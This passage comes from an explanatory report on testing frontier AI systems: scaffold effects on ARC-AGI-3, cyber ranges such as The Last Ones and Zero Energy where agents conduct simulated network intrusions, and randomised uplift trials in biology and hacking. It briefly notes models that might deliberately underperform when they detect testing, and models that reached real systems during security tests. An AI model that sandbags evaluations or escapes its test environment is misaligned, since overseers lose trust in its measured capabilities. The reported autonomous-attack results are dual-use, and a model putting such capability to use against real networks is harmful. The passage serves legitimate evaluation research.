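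The gap has persisted. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapted scaffold (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

Comparisons with people also depend on the configuration. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on a third scaffold that let it write and run code, and the model wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver. The roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the results from this scaffold as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

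### When the interface is in dispute

For a product that informs the public, the deployed configuration matters most, and there may be several. States United's *AI and Elections* examined how AI products answer voters' questions. The testers used a free ChatGPT subscription, Google's AI in an incognito session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. In every condition, the products did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. Testing an account with a history is useful because, if a product adapts to its users, a tester with a fresh account will see different answers from those long-standing users get.

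Testers often prefer a developer interface because a program can send thousands of questions through it, but a company may not run the same safeguards there as on its website. In an invented example, a tester finds 30 errors in 100 answers about polling places, and the company objects that the website has extra safeguards. The tester then puts 100 questions to the website and finds 25 errors. This doesn't settle the objection, because with samples this small, the website's true error rate could plausibly be from 17 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than the developer interface's. The tester could narrow the range by asking more questions, or by putting the same ones to both and comparing the answers pair by pair.

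### Singapore's procedure

Singapore AISI gives the fullest published advice on testing an application as its users experience it. The advice is adapted from a Starter Kit by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. Testers begin with the system's features and safeguards, asking how each feature could fail, which risks the current safeguards don't cover, and what would happen if a safeguard failed. The answers determine how much testing the system needs.

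Next, evaluators build a test environment that matches the live system. They access the system the way its users do and load any earlier conversations that could affect its behaviour. Stand-ins for outside services have to respond as the real services would. Tools sometimes return garbled data or stop working, so the environment should include those failures too. The Singaporean and Korean institutes explored how to set up such environments in a joint exercise on agents.

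The guide recommends mapping the topics, kinds of failure and levels of difficulty, then drawing test cases from each. A small first batch exposes problems before the testers pay for a large one. The cases should resemble the system's actual work, so testers should ask a tool that writes medical notes to summarise consultations rather than answer multiple-choice questions.

How to score an agent depends on how much freedom it has. If it must follow a fixed workflow, testers can check that it called the right tools in the right order. An agent with an open-ended task may reach the goal by another valid route, so testers check the outcome, such as whether it updated a file correctly. They also compare what the agent did with what it claims to have done. Fixed rules work well for objective checks. Language models can grade free text at scale, but they can be inconsistent and may share the biases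 of the system under test, so the guide keeps human experts in the process.

The more closely a test matches one hospital's system, the harder it is to compare the result with one from a bank, or even from another hospital. Singapore AISI lists comparability among the unsolved problems. The procedure covers malicious users of the application itself, but not a criminal who builds a different system on the same model.

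### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests give lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, a limit that Grey and Segerie also stress. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do. In the formula, a test gives the maximum over the systems tried, while a safety claim needs the maximum over all the systems anyone might build.

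Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take their main example from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. They add that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the missing ones from material it reads during the task.

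If an agent fails all of 60 independent attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below about 5%, but only for the configuration tested. Running more attempts would not extend that bound to other configurations.

A defender of testing can reply that nobody needs to know the true maximum. A regulator could use a working upper bound, a level that attackers are unlikely to exceed before the next test. On this view, evaluators should put great effort into elicitation until more effort stops helping, and then add a safety margin.

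The ARC-AGI-3 results show how this could go wrong. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's last two increases in reasoning effort added 4.5 points and then 3.4. If each further increase added three-quarters as much as the one before, the score would level off at about 73%. An evaluator might add a ten-point safety margin and call 83% the ceiling, yet the same model scored 99.9% on the adapted scaffold. Gains from reasoning effort had slowed, but changes to memory could still raise the score a great deal. Computing budget also matters, since agents in simulated networks get further as testers raise it.

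Past gains from elicitation are also a poor guide to how large the margin should be. Naptime multiplied the single-attempt result by 14, and a margin large enough to cover a similar gain would class almost every model as dangerous. The defender can fairly answer that the original 5% came from light elicitation and that a serious effort would have left less room for improvement. That is a reason to trust well-funded tests more, but it doesn't establish how much margin to add.

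The reply is stronger if the margin comes from giving the evaluators advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to train it on the dangerous task. They can then argue that an attacker without those advantages is unlikely to get further than they did. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse, where only the capabilities that people can elicit matter. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are secret. The argument also depends on keeping the weights from being stolen. Barnett and Thiergart judged that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of what the argument requires.

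They also suggested, very tentatively, that elicitation might become easier as developers train models to act as agents, because such models would rely less on special scaffolds. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this some support, since GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% without a special scaffold, using only the memory settings that its developer recommends to every customer. But a tester who left those settings off would still have missed more than a third of the score.

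The argument from advantages fails for a model that acts on its own, because the model may be able to use abilities that no human has managed to elicit. It might also deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested. Training it on successful examples could bring out a hidden skill, but only if people can supply those examples, which they can't do for skills beyond those of any human.

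So a working upper bound is defensible for a limited time, for a particular kind of attacker using a model that the developer still controls. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer can test again and restrict access if the result is bad. A developer who has publicly released the weights can repeat the test but cannot take the model back, so its bound would have to hold against every scaffold that anyone builds later.

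## Testing agents in simulated networks

Evaluators can test hacking more realistically than most dangerous capabilities, because they can simulate a company's computer network, cut it off from the outside world and let an agent attack it. These simulations are called cyber ranges. Armed forces use them for exercises, and AI evaluators have come to rely on them since 2025.

### From puzzles to ranges

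Early tests of hacking skill mostly used capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or a small server, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. A computer can mark the answer, so testers can run many puzzles with little effort. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, began with chat questions in 2023, moved on to puzzles and then built simulated networks, called ranges.

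By 2026 the AI Security Institute's puzzles were becoming too easy for the best models. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Puzzles also test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines and may take human experts hours to weeks. The attacker has to remember what each machine revealed, choose what to try next and recover from mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, built a set of full attack scenarios for this reason. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors.

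An agent can score highly on puzzles and still fail most long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent completes each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the probability per step rose to 98%, the chance of finishing would rise to about 52%. A small gain on puzzles can therefore go with a large gain on whole attacks. These figures only illustrate the pattern, because real agents can retry a failed step.

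### How a range is built and scored

The builders first choose an objective that a computer can check. In The Last Ones, the institute's range modelled on a small company, the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. The builders also decide where the agent starts. The agent in The Last Ones already has access to the network, so the range leaves out the first stage of many real attacks.

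Checkpoints record how far an agent gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from this range, describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. Without checkpoints, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero, which would have hidden the progress of newer models. But this scoring works best when builders have built a route into the network, because they can only define checkpoints along a route they know, and an agent that found a shortcut would be hard to score.

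The evaluators then set a budget in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The largest budget for The Last Ones is 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. No model can hold that much text at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier parts of the run. The scaffold is otherwise fairly simple. The agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and it can use common security-testing software.

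One run is not enough, because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The institute has usually given each model five or ten runs at the largest budget. Each run should start from a clean copy of the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used progress another model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. In a range, leftovers like these would make the second model look better than it was.

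Finally, the builders estimate how long a human expert would take, which gives people outside the field some sense of scale. These estimates are rough. For The Last Ones, the institute's researchers estimated 14 hours in their study and 20 hours in a later post.

### Seven models on two ranges

That study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or a power station.

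Newer models got further with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which the team estimated would take an expert about six of the 14 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

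A larger budget helped too. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest budget. The relationship was log-linear, which means roughly that

**average steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(token budget)**

where a and b differ from model to model. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of steps, b. For Claude Opus 4.6, the institute later reported an average of 16 steps at the larger budget, up from 9.8, so b is about six and doubling the budget adds just under two steps. Each further step therefore costs more than the one before. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens gains as much as going from 50 to 100 million.

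The straight line depends partly on how the builders divided up the attack, since the steps are not equally hard, and it cannot continue past step 32. But for a risk assessment, the practical point is that the evaluator chooses the token budget, and an attacker can choose a bigger one. Folkerts and colleagues point out that using more tokens takes no particular technical skill.

### The Last Ones is solved

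In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, but the seven failed attempts must have averaged fewer than 18, so the overall average doesn't describe the successful or the failed attempts well. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16 steps. The six-step gap between the two models was about as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in Opus 4.6's budget.

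OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came soon after. The news site gentic.news reported that it completed the range in two of ten attempts, and the AI Security Institute later reported three of ten. With so few runs, neither figure shows a clear difference between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, well short of the leaders but about as far as Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads its weights can try to remove its safeguards.

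The institute then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a developer who relied on the April result would have underestimated the later one.

A range's label can also mislead readers about what a result measures. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

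Even the better checkpoint failed four in ten attempts at The Last Ones, so The Decoder's description of the institute's test environment as saturated by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is slightly too strong for the ranges. But the step count has little room left to rise, and a model that finishes easily scores about the same as one that could have gone on to something far harder. The range is still useful for tracking weaker models, including open-weight ones.

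### Zero Energy

The institute responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in two ways. Its network is hardened, meaning its builders followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and they did not deliberately leave a way in. Tests by the consultancy Booz Allen suggest that a planted flaw can make a test much too easy. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that all nine models scored near the maximum when the flaw was planted, but zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library.

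Removing the planted route means the builders no longer know that a solution exists. If every model had failed, the institute could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no usable way in.

The agents were told to gain administrative control of the computers in the company's research division and were given no further guidance. Internet access was off throughout, which was a sensible precaution after a summer in which models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

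The AI Security Institute announced the outcome on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from its technical report, as Zorz (2026) summarises it in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
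| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Many headlines cited the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long. A fair comparison with people would need human attackers on the same network. Some coverage instead compared the five hours with the five months people had spent building the network, which, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, compares passing a test with building it.

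GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at an average of about $2.30 per million. At that rate, using the full 100-million-token budget for The Last Ones would cost about $230. A criminal group that already had the model without its safeguards could afford many failed attempts.

The institute's researchers were most struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. No model had behaved like this in the institute's earlier ranges. Part of the reason may be that those ranges gave models less need to work this way, since a planted route rewards an agent for finding the weakness the builders intended.

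### What the caveats take away

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for the intruder, so an agent could act conspicuously for 15 hours without anyone responding. The test provides no evidence that the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage on a live network.

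Separate tests by Irregular suggest that this gap could matter a great deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of attempts at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Its evasion score was 52%, barely above the older model's 51%. It also took a median of nearly two days to solve Zero Energy, which would give an alert security team some time to notice.

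The models also had an advantage because the institute had misconfigured the network, which let the agents reach more of the internal systems at the start than intended. They still had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy therefore can't show that the models could break into such a company from outside. The comparison with The Last Ones is less affected, because that range also starts after the attacker has gained access.

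The network also differed from most corporate networks. It was smaller, ran entirely on the company's own premises without cloud services, and had no real users or forgotten old software. These differences could bias the result in either direction. A real network may offer more ways in, because users fall for tricks and old software has security holes, but it also gives an attacker more to search through. Most organisations now use a cloud provider to check who is logging in, and Zero Energy did not test whether a model could get past such a check.

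Several smaller points make the network easier to attack than a well-run one would be today. Its software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the builders had to turn off one built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The objective was also narrow. Taking control of a set of computers is an important stage in an attack, but a ransomware group would still have to find and lock the backups, and then get paid.

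Despite these caveats, the tests support a fairly strong conclusion. Both Astra models could reliably find their own way through a small hardened network for a few hundred dollars, starting from a foothold, with safeguards off and nobody responding to the attack. The tests also show an improvement since July, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network with its safeguards off. The caveats about the range don't explain that difference, although better prompting might have narrowed it.

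The results don't show that anyone with a subscription could now break into a real company, and they are little help in predicting how many attacks will follow. In the formula for expected harm, a range mainly helps estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds, and only for part of the attack. Martin noted in September that nobody had yet seen a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. That was before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

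Tests can also understate what an agent can do. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled human guiding the agent could improve on them. Irregular's researchers were more cautious overall. They concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but they saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

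The two findings are compatible if "hardened" means something different in each. Zero Energy had a hardened design, but it lacked some protections and had no security team, so it would not count as hardened under a stricter definition. The definition matters because OpenAI's description of its "Critical" level of cyber capability refers to hardened targets, and the institute thinks its results support that rating for both models. Evaluators would avoid some of this confusion if they listed which protections were running.

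### Adding defenders

The next version of Zero Energy will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, which should fix the problem with the starting position. Adding defenders is harder. RAND researchers argue that tests of offensive hacking should include them, and the institute had already announced in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

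On a passive range, where no one defends the network, a failed attempt only uses up some of the agent's tokens. The agent can try a thousand ways in and set off every alarm, and the network will stay the same. A defender may respond to one clumsy attempt by blocking that route or cancelling a password. A patient agent that makes few mistakes could then do better than a careless one that knows more techniques, so models could rank differently than they do on a passive range.

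Some researchers have begun to use AI agents as the defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes two existing exercises, one based on a technology company with about 20 machines and the other on two organisations that run critical infrastructure. In the better of two sessions with no defender, an AI attacker took over the company's network in 4 hours 11 minutes, gaining full control of 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which uses the same two exercises, reports that the infrastructure network was much harder to take over. Attackers needed several sessions, and most sessions ended with only part of the network under their control.

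*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a paper by the security company Alias Robotics, reports that an automated defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, and stopped them completely in several military configurations. Alias Robotics was promoting its own technology, so outside testers should repeat the experiment. Even so, the range suggests that the result depends heavily on who is defending and how.

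That dependence is one reason defended ranges cost more. On a passive range, testing three models ten times each takes 30 runs. Testing each model ten times against each of four defenders takes 120. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the attackers' tokens alone would rise from about $5,000 to about $20,000. The evaluators would also have to pay for the defenders' tokens, and a defender has to keep watch even when nothing is happening. Costs also vary with the defender's strategy. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, two strategies protected the targets equally well, but one cost a fraction of the other.

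Human defenders would be more realistic but far more expensive. A security team would have to work six eight-hour shifts to cover one run of GPT-6 Astra's median length, and 12 such runs would last more than 500 hours. The defenders would also recognise the agent's habits by the fifth run, so the later runs would not be a fair comparison with the earlier ones unless the evaluators kept bringing in new teams.

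The builders also need to simulate staff who send email and open files, so that evaluators can count how often a defender disrupts ordinary work. Otherwise a defender could score well by disconnecting every machine, which would stop almost any attack but leave a company unable to operate. Zero Energy had no simulated staff, and adding them would lengthen a building process that already took five months.

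The expense may still be worthwhile, because a fixed network can become too easy as soon as a better model appears, and Zero Energy stayed difficult for only one round of tests. Evaluators could keep a defended range difficult by replacing the defender with a newer model, but they would then have to rerun the old attackers against it to compare results from different years.

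## Trials that measure how much AI helps people cause harm

A cyber range tests an agent working on its own. For many feared harms, a person still has to do much of the work, so evaluators also measure how much further that person gets with an AI system. They call this increase uplift. They compare against what the person could do with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and videos, because a chatbot that only repeats what anyone could find online adds little to the danger.

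If a share *a* of people succeed at a task with AI, and a share *c* succeed without it, evaluators can express uplift in two ways:

**difference = a − c**

**ratio = a ÷ c**

If AI raises a success rate from 1% to 5%, or from 50% to 54%, the difference is four percentage points in both cases, but the ratio is 5 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. The difference gives the number of extra successes per hundred people who try. The ratio fits more easily into a risk model, which multiplies the probabilities of successive stages.

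*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio. If some people succeed with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the system has given people a new capability. In small groups, an infinite ratio can also occur by chance. If AI makes no difference and 1% of people succeed either way, a trial with 76 people per group has about a one-in-four chance of producing an infinite ratio.

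The word "uplift" also causes confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Security Institute reserves it for gains on harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no people involved.

### Designing a trial

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the AI, so the two groups should differ in little else. Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't would be less reliable, because the users may be more motivated or skilled to begin with.

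Participants should resemble the people who evaluators fear might misuse AI. Most trials recruit novices, since a common worry is that AI could replace years of training.

The tools available to the control group determine what the trial measures. If the group has the internet but no AI, the trial measures the total uplift from AI, whereas giving the group last year's models would measure what a new model adds. The latter is closer to the question a developer faces before a release. Keeping a control group away from AI has become difficult now that search engines display AI answers. If some members use AI anyway, the uplift will look smaller than it is.

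Asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be unethical, so researchers choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. The trial has to last long enough for people to fail, learn and try again, but developers may replace the models under test before a long trial ends. Participants will know whether they have AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. The people who score the results should not be told who had AI, because knowing could sway their judgement.

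### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in biology. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

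All participants first received four hours of training in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology requests switched off. The control group could read discussion forums but not post questions, and the team blocked AI tools on its devices and network. Four people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use in the exit survey, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

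The five tasks together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence but use only harmless materials. Participants measured tiny volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured an amount of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Samples carried codes, and two coordinators mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them.

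Before the trial, the team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five people without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
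| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

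None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and there the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That result deserves some caution, because with five tasks there is up to a 23% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and leaving out people who missed sessions can undo some of the balance that randomisation created.

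The strongest sign of a benefit came from partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

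The models' errors and the participants' habits help explain why the benefit was not larger. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices had trouble spotting the mistakes. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so it is unclear how much extra practice with AI would have helped.

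### What the null result rules out

If a trial finds no significant difference, AI may have made no difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given the trial 90% power with 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the team had expected.

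The calculation can be redone with the actual control rate. For a test at the 5% level that looks only for improvement, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting satisfies approximately

**a − c = 1.645 × √[2m(1 − m)/n] + 0.842 × √[(a(1 − a) + c(1 − c))/n]**

where n is the number of people per group and m is the average of a and c. The first term is how large the difference must be to count as significant. The second is the extra margin needed for a real effect to clear that bar four times in five.

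With 76 people per group and a 6.6% success rate without AI, the success rate with AI would have had to reach about 21%, more than triple, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An approximate calculation gives just over 20%, but the exact test that the team used is stricter when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues' own estimate is a little more favourable, with a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%, but only a 36% chance for a rise to about 12%. The trial would have needed roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

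Power describes the effects a trial can be expected to detect, but once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to what they exclude. This trial's interval runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, and the ratio could be as high as 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it does not rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal for a catastrophic risk.

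Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following a null result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. The result would depend on how the limit was expressed, because the same data would have met a limit of ten extra successes per hundred people but not one set as a twofold ratio.

The trial did rule out what most experts had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The virologists' forecasts, 30% and 40%, were furthest from the actual rates.

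Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. They estimated that the chance would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found 5% success without AI and 25% with it. In their judgement, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double their initial estimate of the risk, since a novice would face many other obstacles.

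### The same generation of models on a screen

Novices gained far more from similar models when the tasks needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered hard biology questions or did design and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and they did better with it on seven of eight sets of tasks. Experts had also tried four of those sets, and novices with AI beat experts without it on three of them.

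The paper says novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of the success rates is about 3.4. The design was also weaker than the laboratory trial's. Only ten people did the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it rather than being randomly assigned. Some questions were available online, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each.

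These flaws probably don't explain the whole gap between the two studies. Both gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the participants. A correct answer from the model is enough to complete an on-screen task, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the model's advice by hand.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and on most question sets the best model outscored the novices who were using AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, the model scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. The novices were discarding or spoiling good answers. This fits the laboratory finding that people often failed to use the models as well as they could have, and it suggests that uplift could grow as users gain experience, even if the models stay the same.

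### Hacking with chatbots and with agents

RAND ran a randomised trial for the AI Security Institute to test how much AI helps people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part, some novices and some with technical skills. They attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots.

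As in the laboratory trial, most of the estimated uplift was not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so Aguirre and colleagues think that AI mainly helped people to get started and keep going. Half of the AI users had requests refused, so the hacking trial measured the models together with some of their safeguards. The laboratory trial had largely avoided refusals by switching filters off.

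In April 2026 RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code using two newer models. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs commands by itself. It solved every challenge in under an hour, while people in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used plain requests that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung.

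This second study involved no novices and no control group, so it does not measure uplift directly. Its conclusion that anyone who can install the agent can now carry out such attacks is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for these challenges, because almost nobody in the first trial could complete the harder ones and the agent needed very little from its user, but it doesn't extend to defended networks.

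The results point in different directions mainly because the person's role changed. In both trials, people had to understand a chatbot's advice, notice its mistakes and carry out each step. With the agent, they had to do almost none of this. The models had also improved. RAND changed the model and the software around it at the same time, so the two studies cannot show how much each change contributed. Comparing novices who use the newer models as chatbots with novices who use them as agents would separate the two effects.

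This change suits hacking well because every step happens on a computer. An agent equally skilled in biology could plan every laboratory step and choose the materials, but someone would still have to keep the cells alive. The April result is therefore a reason to distrust older null results for digital tasks, and a weaker reason to distrust them for laboratory work. Among laboratory tasks, it applies most to DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right sequences and materials.

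### The case for making uplift a core measure

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the usual safety tests don't measure uplift, the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it. Benchmarks test the model without a user. Human raters judge its answers but don't try to use them. Teams that attack a model's safeguards usually stop once it produces something harmful, without checking whether the output would help anyone more than a web search. Yet developers refer to uplift in their own safety policies, for example by promising to act if a model would "significantly help" people to deploy biological weapons.

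A review of nine published trials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and RAND found them hard to compare. Four did not report the number of participants, and only one released its data. The uplift ratios ranged from 0.94, for teams planning biological attacks, to 2.5, for people using Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for such plans, but a later trial of the same model found a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant.

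Their proposed standard has three groups: people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. The AI-alone group shows whether people add anything to the model's work or only pass it on. Without that group, readers of Zhang and colleagues' results would have credited the novices with the models' skill.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The laboratory trial was large enough by that standard, since it had about a 99% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33%. It would be too small only if a doubling were also a concern, so someone has to decide which increase matters before choosing the sample size.

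*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05, to keep false findings out of policy. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. A trial that met both standards would need about 730 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%, nearly ten times as many as the laboratory trial had. If researchers cannot afford a trial that large, missing a real danger seems worse than a false alarm when the harm would be catastrophic, at least if the developer would respond to an alarm with a safeguard it can later relax.

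### Cost, ethics and outdated results

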